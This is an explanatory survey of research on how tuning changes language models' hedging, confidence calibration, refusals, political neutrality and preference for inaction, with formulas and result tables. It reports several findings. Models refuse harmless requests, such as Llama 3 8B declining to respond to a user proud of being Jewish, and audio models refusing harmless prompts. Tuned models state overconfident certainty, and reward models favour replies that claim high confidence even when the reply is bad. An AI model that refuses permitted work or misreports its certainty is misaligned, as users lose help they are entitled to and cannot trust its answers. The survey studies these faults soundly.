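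How much hedging affects a verdict also depends on the judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added weakeners and strengtheners to answers that five judge models compared, and all five changed some of their verdicts. More capable judges changed theirs less often. On the instruction-following part of the experiment, the judges tended to prefer neutral wording to strengthened wording, much like the human raters in the data Zhou and colleagues studied.

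Tuning can therefore increase or reduce hedging. The older base-model comparison and the newer reward-model tests both suggest that it reduces expressed doubt in answers to factual questions, but preference tuning on a judge's labels has increased expressed doubt in image descriptions. These experiments didn't test disclaimers or replies that lay out both sides, so they offer little evidence for or against the impression that tuning fills chatbots with "consult a professional" and "there are arguments on both sides".

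A developer can also set the level of hedging on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write image captions in which too many hedges reduce the reward:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\big(-0.1 \cdot \max(0,\ n - n_{\text{free}})\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of phrases in the caption that match a list of hedging cues, such as "possibly" and "looks like", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that grows with the caption's length. One hedge over the allowance cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%. The allowance leaves room for ordinary doubt, and the penalty is meant to stop a model from raising its score by hedging everything. But beyond the allowance, the penalty for a "possibly" is the same whether or not the picture is unclear.

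## Confidence: whether a tuned model's certainty matches its accuracy

There are three ways to tell how sure a chatbot is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The first is the probability it assigns to the answer. If it would say "Canberra" in 80 of 100 fresh attempts, that probability is about 80%. The second is the number it gives when asked how confident it is, which might be 95%. The third is its wording, since "I think it's Canberra" sounds less sure than "It's Canberra". The three can disagree because the number and the wording are text, and a model can learn to write "95%" from its training examples whether or not it is right 95% of the time.

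Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are correct, it is well calibrated on them. If only 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 points. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

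$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 55 right, a gap of 5 points. Its ECE over all 200 answers is 12.5 points.

ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, and a low value doesn't mean the confidence is useful. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system that guesses at random on yes–no questions and always reports 50% confidence gets a perfect score. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

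### The first comparisons

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probabilities the largest models gave each letter closely matched how often that answer was correct, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

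In a brief side experiment, an RLHF version of these models was badly calibrated, but raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, largely fixed this on three different tests. A temperature of $T$ turns odds of $o$ into $o^{1/T}$, so at the experiment's setting of 2.5, a probability of 97% (odds of about 32 to 1) becomes 80% (4 to 1). Because the same temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF had probably exaggerated the model's confidence by a similar factor throughout and left most of the underlying information intact.

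OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the same comparison on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The ECE rose from 0.7 points for the base model to 7.4 points after post-training. Lost ability probably doesn't explain the increase, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams in the report.

Tian and colleagues tested whether a tuned model's stated confidence could make up for its damaged probabilities. They put trivia, science and common-misconception questions to five chatbots. They estimated the probability of each chatbot's most common answer by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with it. They compared this share with the confidence the chatbot stated when asked, and with the confidence it stated after offering four guesses and rating each one. The table shows the calibration error on the science questions.

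| Chatbot | Sampled probability | Stated number, one guess | Stated number, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

On the questions about common misconceptions, asking a model to state its confidence as a number helped only a little, and it made both Claude models worse. Asking for four guesses helped every model, but even the best stated numbers left an error of about 0.2 or more. On trivia, a single stated number cut ChatGPT's error from 0.140 to 0.068. Tian and colleagues didn't ask any base model to state its confidence, so their results can't show whether asking restores the calibration that tuning removed.

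### Why a reward pushes probabilities to extremes

Suppose a model meets many questions that look alike to it. Its favourite answer is right on 60% of them and its second choice on the other 40%. If it gives the favourite a probability of $c$, its average next-token loss is

$$-0.6 \log c - 0.4 \log(1-c).$$

The loss falls from 0.696 at $c = 0.7$ to its minimum of 0.673 at $c = 0.6$. Pretraining therefore moves the model's confidence towards its accuracy, though nobody set calibration as a goal.

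Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule such as "whenever you are 70% confident, lower it to 60%" would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining leaves no such easy improvement unused, which is plausible but only partly proved. For answers longer than one token, the model must also be able to predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will give.

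Now replace the loss with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

$$0.6c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.2c,$$

which keeps rising until $c = 1$. The best strategy is to give the favourite answer every time, with a probability of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. The KL penalty for drifting from the starting model holds this back. By the solution for the RLHF objective, a reward gap of 0.2 with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the favourite's odds by $e^2$, which takes its probability from 60% to 92%. With $\beta = 0.05$ the probability reaches 99%. The model also gets more answers right, because it picks its weaker second choice less often, so accuracy and overconfidence rise together.

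Preference tuning works the same way, but with raters' approval in place of correctness, so it can make a wrong answer more probable if raters tend to like it. The 2026 position paper *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* concludes that most benchmarks also reward confident guessing, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

### Why stated confidence may rise too

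This argument covers probabilities. The confidence score a model writes in its reply could rise for a different reason, if the reward model gives higher rewards to replies that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10), to good and bad replies from a benchmark for reward models. The reward models consistently rated the same reply higher when it had a high confidence score, even if the reply was bad.

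Their training results are less clear than this suggests. Ordinary RLHF on Llama 3 8B lowered the ECE of stated confidence in nine of twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, ECE fell from 20.8 to 17.3 points while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. A model that answers "9 out of 10" to every question will look better calibrated as it gets more answers right. The AUROC of the stated confidence barely changed (0.589 before, 0.582 after), so RLHF did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

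But the prompts in that training run never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference for high scores could have little effect. A second run used the same reward model but added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA then rose to 22.2 points, above its level before RLHF, and its AUROC fell to 0.511, close to chance. This run is a better test of the mechanism, and the Llama result supports Leng and colleagues. The same change had almost no effect on Mistral 7B's calibration on those questions.

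### Base and tuned models in 2025 and 2026

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and tuned models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each question 50 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

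In one series of models built on Mistral 7B, calibration was still fairly good after instruction tuning but much worse after DPO. This fits the argument about rewards, because instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining.

Base models lost their calibration and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often led the other answers by only a modest margin. If 30 of a model's 50 attempts agree, its confidence is measured as 60%, even though the answer is nearly certain to be correct.

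Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of tuning and the chat template. They measured the probabilities that six pairs of models gave to the four answer letters on MMLU, and tested each tuned model with and without its template. The ECE figures are in points.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | Accuracy, base → tuned with template |
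|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73% → 74% |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 15.8 points with the template and 13.1 without it. The template can reverse the result of a comparison on judgement tasks, but here it only widened the gap between tuned and base models. In each family, the smaller tuned model had the higher ECE.

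Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked base models to state their confidence, which the 2023 study hadn't done. They asked each model for a percentage for each of the four options in turn. In all six pairs the base model's numbers were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 39 points against 61 for the tuned models with their template. Both figures are high partly because three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that gives every option 90% is off by 65 points. Even so, asking the tuned models for a number did not make them as well calibrated as their base models.

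Part of the problem is that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. When the same answer was in the assistant's turn instead of the user's, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average, and confidence expressed in words such as "very high" was 27 points higher. Pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right may therefore be a simple fix. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages by 18 points on average, but by only 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

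Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR), the main method for training reasoning models, seems to make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLVR on an already tuned Qwen3-8B improved its mathematics but raised a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362 on problems from a 2024 competition. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two model lines from the base model through each stage of tuning and found that DPO and RLVR multiplied confident errors by up to 13.7. This figure doesn't measure calibration by itself, because confident errors can increase when a model becomes more confident about everything, including its correct answers.

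Tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images. After fine-tuning, their calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. A tuned model's confidence can also depend on the question's wording. According to *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the base model.

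### Training and repairing confidence

A developer can reward calibration directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formula for one such method, RLCR:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an average reward of 0.40, while stating 70% gives 0.49, the highest average any stated confidence can give. A model that states its exact chance of being right, $p$, gets an average reward of $p^2$, so it still gains by answering better.

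The method depends on the model already varying its stated confidence before this training starts. The training algorithm samples several replies to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every reply states 95% confidence, the algorithm has no reply with a lower number to reinforce.

RLCR needs an answer key, which open-ended questions don't have. Leng and colleagues proposed a version that uses the reward model instead:

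$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the reply with its confidence score removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward of an above-average reply and lowers that of a below-average one. On CommonsenseQA this reduced Llama's ECE to 4.6 points, with accuracy at 77.0%. However, it calibrates the model to the reward model's scores, so the calibration depends on how accurate those scores are.

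*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods for improving calibration made Qwen3-8B less accurate, and several newer methods try to avoid that loss. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) measures confidence by the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of a written number, and it reports gains in both accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained on stated confidence gave low confidence for most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

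Other repairs don't change the model's weights. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each token instead of using one for everything, and report 10% to 50% better calibration than earlier methods. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to calibrate a tuned model without labelled answers. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2 to 7.0 points. A small base model can therefore correct a much stronger chatbot from another company, which is good evidence that base models are calibrated and lose that calibration in tuning.

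### How a model can hedge often and still be overconfident

Suppose a chatbot writes "probably" in all 100 of its answers, and readers take the word to mean a 75% chance of being correct. If only 50 of the answers are correct, the chatbot is overconfident by 25 percentage points, even though it hedged every time. And because "probably" appears in right and wrong answers alike, it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check.

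Tian and colleagues had chatbots express their confidence by choosing a phrase from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.241. When they instead set each phrase's probability to GPT-4's accuracy when using that phrase on a separate set of questions, the error fell to 0.082. Much of the error therefore came from the difference between what the phrases mean to people and how often GPT-4 was right when it used them.

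Correcting a model's probabilities doesn't correct its wording. Zhou and colleagues raised the temperature of RLHF models to the maximum, and the models still produced expressions of certainty more often than expressions of doubt. Yeh and colleagues developed a method that changes the wording itself. It estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and has a language model rewrite the answer with hedges that readers would interpret as the corrected level of confidence. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the method.

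A disclaimer such as "This isn't legal advice" doesn't express doubt about the claim before it. If three in ten of the claims a chatbot states without hedging are wrong, it is overconfident, however many disclaimers it adds.

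## Refusing, and declining to take a side

A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Neutrality means responding to a contested question, such as "Should my town close its main street to cars?", without taking a position on it.

| Response | Sample reply | What the user doesn't get |
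|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss local politics." | Any help |
| Abstention | "I don't know enough about your town's traffic to say." | A verdict, because the model lacks the facts |
| Neutrality | "Supporters expect cleaner air, and opponents expect shops to lose trade. It depends which matters more to you." | A verdict, whatever the model knows |
| Hedged answer | "It should probably close the street." | A firm commitment |
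| Recommending inaction | "No. Leave the street as it is." | Nothing |

The question is harmless, so the refusal in the first row is an over-refusal. The last reply takes a side as firmly as "Yes, close it" would, so counting refusals or hedges can't show whether a model favours inaction. A model often stays neutral by hedging between both sides, but it can also do so by giving only facts.

Researchers define refusal differently, so refusal rates from different studies are often not comparable. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale from a full answer to a complete shutdown, and the second step, "soft/partial refusal", includes hedging. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts any answer that takes no position as a refusal. The neutral reply in the table is therefore a refusal by Timoneda's definition, but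 a test of over-refusal could treat it as an ordinary answer.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers can teach refusal at both main stages of tuning. For instruction tuning, they write safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal. For preference tuning, they add pairs of replies in which the refusal is preferred to the compliant answer.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training step that OpenAI added for its reasoning models o1 and o3. A model first answers each request with the written safety policy in its prompt. Developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to apply the policy from memory.

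Training on refusals can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that share words with harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a process that has frozen my computer?" Suppose 1,000 training prompts contain the word "kill" and the right reply to 950 of them is a refusal. A model that relied on that word alone would refuse 95% of such prompts and fit its training data well. If developers add 900 harmless prompts containing "kill", each with a helpful answer, the share of refusals falls to 50%. The word then no longer predicts the right reply, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence.

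The same correction works in reinforcement learning. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages the score from a reward model that favours helpful answers with the score from a judge model that checks for refusals.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found mistakes of this kind in real models. When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B declined to respond on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. They conclude that over-refusing models respond to surface signs of risk rather than to what the user wants. This fits earlier work summarised by Reblitz-Richardson, in which models developed a broad grasp of morality during pretraining, but post-training added a thin control over refusal that drew on only a narrow part of it. A model may therefore represent the difference between killing a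 process and killing a person and still refuse both requests.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Two older benchmarks established the usual way to measure over-refusal. XSTest, from 2023, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. OR-Bench, from 2024, collects harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Its classifier sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal in its over-refusal rate.

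A model can get a low refusal rate by answering everything, so Al Hasan and Biswas also measured how often 21 open-weight tuned models complied with harmful requests. The table gives five of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
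| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Qwen did well on both and Airavata did badly on both, so over-refusal isn't simply a side effect of making a model safe. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the differences mainly to post-training, because models from one family behaved alike across generations. But models in a family may also share pretraining data, and the study included no base models, so pretraining could also explain the similarity.

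These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and in July it put Opus 5's rate among the lowest of any recent model. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the underlying model "rarely over-refused" harmless requests on sensitive topics.

Fable 5.1 comes with separate classifiers that screen for dangerous uses, and these can still block harmless requests. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers cautiously and expects them to stop some harmless work. Such a block looks to the user like a refusal, but it doesn't show how tuning changed the model.

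Low over-refusal rates on written requests don't carry over to every kind of input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept audio on harmless requests that seem harmful. Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of these requests and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background.

The wording of a refusal matters too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined refusals from 16 models and found them mostly explicit and strongly moralising. The models softened them mainly by offering a safer alternative. A model that refuses to help someone with a frozen computer may therefore also reprimand them for asking.

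Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on a single index that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Refusals count for more, and OR-Bench is one of the index's five tests. The index deliberately leaves out questions where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as those about ideology, so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles a political dispute.

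### Abstaining for lack of knowledge

Abstention helps when the model would otherwise have answered incorrectly, but a model with poorly calibrated confidence will also abstain on questions it would have got right. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

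Models also answer when they should hold back. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. The models gave a substantive answer between 58.0% and 98.8% of the time, when it would have been better to ask for clarification or decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to refuse ambiguous prompts in long runs, an effect of giving it the prompts one after another in the same session. The pattern disappeared in a revised analysis that used a separate session for each prompt.

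### OpenAI's move to safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to comply or decline depending on how harmful the user's purpose seems. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the difficulty with a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display. A full answer could help a user build explosives, but a refusal would be useless to one planning a holiday show.

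With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began to train on the safety of the reply instead of the apparent intent of the request. As Yuan and colleagues explain, instruction tuning now teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail (a safe completion), and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

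$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose a fully detailed answer to the firework question scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, general guidance scores 0.6 and 1.0, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the general guidance. For the frozen computer, a direct answer can score 1.0 on both counts, and a refusal loses nearly all of the reward.

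Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated both models' replies to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

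The gain for harmless requests was smaller than these figures suggest. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, automatically graded helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than one point, on a four-point scale, for malicious ones. A bare refusal gets the lowest score and a reply with safety information gets a higher one, so much of the improvement came from more useful refusals. Safe completions also make refusal rates harder to interpret, because a reply that withholds the key detail may count as an answer.

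### Base and tuned models on contested questions

On political questions, tuned models take a neutral position more often than their base models. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". Its continuations showed no consistent political position and matched whatever voice the opening suggested. The Instruct model described the Medicare proposal in neutral terms, called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and began listing the arguments.

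Tam concludes that tuning taught the model a norm of political neutrality, but at least some of the apparent neutrality may come from a general habit of listing options. Given the non-political prompt "The best way to cook a steak is", the base model recommended searing the meat and finishing it in the oven, while the Instruct model called it a matter of personal preference and listed several methods. Tam treats the two replies as similar, but they differ in the same way as the replies to political prompts. Some of the difference may also arise because the base model was finishing a sentence, while the Instruct model was answering a user.

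*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer numbers from a multiple-choice test. It showed models posts by politicians and asked, in five different wordings, whether they supported each post, opposed it, were neutral or were not sure. The table shows how often three pairs of models chose "neutral" and how consistent their answers were across the wordings.

| Model | Neutral answers, base → tuned | Agreement across wordings | Agreement without "neutral" and "not sure" |
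|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

Gemma became less consistent after tuning, but the last column shows that it didn't switch between support and opposition more often. Instead, it took a side under some wordings and stayed neutral under others. Osman and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained for neutrality. The base models almost never chose "neutral", which might also reflect how they handle a multiple-choice layout, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

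Tuned models can be neutral in conversation and still lean strongly when a test forces a choice. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) limited models to yes-or-no answers on political questions. Llama 70B's average probability of "yes" was 55% before tuning and 50% after, but the spread around that average grew from 9 percentage points to 41. The base model was close to undecided on most questions, while the tuned model was often nearly certain of one answer or the other.

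Commercial chatbots differ widely in how often they take a side. In *MillStone* (2025), Claude Opus 4 declined to take a stance on reparations for slavery 74.4% of the time, even though the prompts explicitly asked for one. The other models declined an average of 0.2% of the time.

Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six chatbots, in which scripted users revealed their politics before asking a question. On abortion, GPT adjusted its position to match each user, while Gemma always declined to take one. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and other users almost never. All six adapted to the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on politics doesn't come from an inability to express opinions. The experiment doesn't show that tuning alone causes this restraint, because companies can also add instructions and filters to the finished product.

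### Why developers want neutrality, and when it misleads

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published reasons for their models to avoid taking sides. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant in its constitution, which describes the values it wants Claude to have. People in these roles serve people of all political views and need all of them to see the service as fair. In its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, OpenAI objects to an assistant steering users towards its own agenda.

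Even-handedness in this sense means treating opposing sides alike, which doesn't require silence. Anthropic tests this with paired prompts that request arguments for opposing positions, and a model can pass by writing a good case for each. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 90% for even-handedness with 1% refusals, and Grok 4.3 at 53% with 10% refusals. When users asked for one side only, GPT-5.5 added opposing views 37% of the time. The study treats adding these views as a stylistic choice largely separate from fairness.

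The main objection to neutrality is that it misinforms people when the evidence is lopsided. If a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate and the reply gives each side a paragraph, the layout suggests that scientists are still undecided. The same can happen with moral arguments, where one side's case may rest on a false premise even if many people accept it. In their documents, Anthropic rules out false balance where the evidence is clear, and OpenAI wants the attention each view gets to reflect the evidence behind it.

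Chatbots mostly follow that line. On climate change and Nazism, five of Timoneda's six systems held the same position whoever was asking, and the exception, Grok, conceded the most to climate sceptics. But Timoneda argues that deciding which questions are settled is itself a form of political speech, which companies can change without notice.

Readers also can't tell from a neutral reply whether the evidence is balanced or the developer wanted no answer. Timoneda cites Urman and Makhortykh (2025), who found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English, a difference that the evidence can't explain.

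## The preference for inaction and the preference for "no"

One recommendation to do nothing, such as "Leave the street as it is", is weak evidence that a chatbot is biased, because doing nothing is often right. It suggests bias only if the chatbot would still have recommended doing nothing when doing nothing led to the opposite result. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias, and they described it in people decades before anyone tested language models for it.

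### Omission bias in people

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, define omission bias as the tendency to favour omissions, such as letting someone die, over otherwise equivalent commissions, such as killing someone. They asked a small group of people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevented the flu but sometimes killed the child. Each person gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. The average answer was about 5.5 in 10,000, although someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept up to 9.

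In another version the vaccine was harmless but sometimes failed, so any vaccinated child who died would die of flu. The average answer rose to about 7.1. A given death rate is just as bad for the child in both versions, so people were reacting to whether their own decision would cause the death.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron had found something similar when they asked people to choose between an illness with a 20% risk of death and a treatment with a 15% risk. In 13% of cases, people turned the treatment down because they did not want to be responsible for deaths. When the experimenters swapped the two risks, people chose the more dangerous treatment only 2% of the time. Ritov and Baron point out that most people in these experiments showed no bias, and that a substantial minority accounts for the average bias.

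Omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, because doing so usually takes no action. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated the two using situations in which a change would happen unless someone objected. They gave 50 people choices, such as between two insurance policies, and varied both which option the person already had and which one they would get by doing nothing. Some people changed their choice depending on which option required action, and 72% of those conflicting choices favoured inaction. Others changed their choice depending on which option was the current one, and 51% of those conflicting choices favoured the status quo, about what chance would produce.

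The preference for inaction depends on whether the outcome is better or worse than the alternative. In Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias*, people always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that led to it. When the outcome was the better one, the difference shrank or reversed.

### One deer, four questions

To test a language model for omission bias, researchers need pairs of questions in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, so doing nothing leaves the deer to suffer. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects, so doing nothing ends its suffering.

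Lee and colleagues ask the first and third questions in the table below. The second and fourth are the same questions, reworded so that "yes" means doing nothing. Each column shows how someone with a single, consistent preference would answer.

| Question | End the suffering | Keep the deer alive | Prefer inaction | Prefer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend waits. "Will you have your friend kill the deer?" | Yes | No | No | No |
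| The friend waits. "Will you leave the deer as it is?" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The friend is about to act. "Will you stop your friend?" | No | Yes | No | No |
| The friend is about to act. "Will you let your friend go ahead?" | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Someone who follows a moral rule against killing animals would give the answers in the "keep the deer alive" column, refusing to order the killing but stepping in to prevent it. This rule sometimes requires action, which distinguishes it from omission bias. A preference for keeping the deer in its present state would produce the same answers, so other scenarios are needed to distinguish that preference from the moral rule.

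Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and this view is harder to tell from omission bias. Ordering the killing harms the deer, and stopping the friend also harms it by prolonging its pain. Someone who holds this view could decline to do either, and their answers would match the "prefer inaction" column exactly. Whether to call that a bias depends on whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm is sound, which researchers can't determine from any set of answers.

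A "no" bias is a preference for answering "no", whatever "no" means in the question. The person in the last column acts in two of the four cases, because "no" means acting in those cases.

### Measuring each pull separately

A model can have both biases at once, so researchers need to know how much each contributes. Suppose a model answers a balanced set of dilemmas, in which each outcome follows from action as often as from inaction. Any preference for particular outcomes then cancels, and a model with neither bias would choose action 50% of the time. Let $i$ be the pull towards inaction and $n$ the pull towards "no", both in percentage points. When "yes" means acting, both pulls work against action. When "no" means acting, they oppose each other:

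$$\text{action when it means "yes"} = 50 - i - n$$
$$\text{action when it means "no"} = 50 - i + n$$

If the model chooses action 20% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, its average is 35%. That is 15 points below an even split, so $i = 15$. The two cases differ by 30 points, and the pull towards "no" is half of that, so $n = 15$ as well.

A researcher who asked only questions where "yes" meant acting would find that the model chose action 20% of the time and might report a 30-point preference for inaction, twice the true size. One who asked only the reworded questions would see an even split and report no bias. The calculation assumes that the two preferences add together, which can't hold near 0% or 100%, where one may leave no room for the other to change the result.

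### Four chatbots compared with people

The main evidence that chatbots have both biases comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct either to advise someone or to predict what a person would decide.

Study 1 compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen of its 22 problems were moral dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective-action problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this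 was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. A model that was only following rules would have favoured action when a rule required it.

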